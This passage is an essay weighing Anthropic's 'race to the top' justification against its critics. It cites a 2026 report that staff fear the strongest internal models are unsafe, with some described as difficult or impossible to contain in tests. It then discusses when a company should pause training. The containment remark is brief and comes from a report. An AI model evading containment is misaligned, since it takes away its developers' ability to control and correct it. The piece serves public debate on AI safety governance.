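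Anthropic's best reply to its critics is that they haven't described a better world that it could bring about alone. If it closed, companies with lower safety scores would get its customers and some of its staff, and governments would hear only from those companies. The critics' best answer is that the "race to the top" argument can excuse almost anything. Anthropic can say that a faster release keeps it at the frontier or that breaking a promise keeps it flexible, and every rival can also justify itself by pointing to someone worse. If stopping would matter only when Anthropic is ahead, it would have to stop when it has the most to lose, and it now has shareholders to answer to.

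The argument now applies to systems that already exist. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources are anonymous and some don't work at either company, so readers can't tell from the article how common these fears are among staff.

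OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If internal models can be unsafe, the company has to be willing to stop training as well as delay releases. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that, in his personal view, no fixed level of ability should trigger a pause. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond to it or dismiss it.

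That is a sensible way to maximise expected value, but outsiders can't check anything until the company has decided. Anthropic could state in advance which test results would make it stop even if its rivals continued, and which would make it stop only if they did too. It could also let independent evaluators publish the results.
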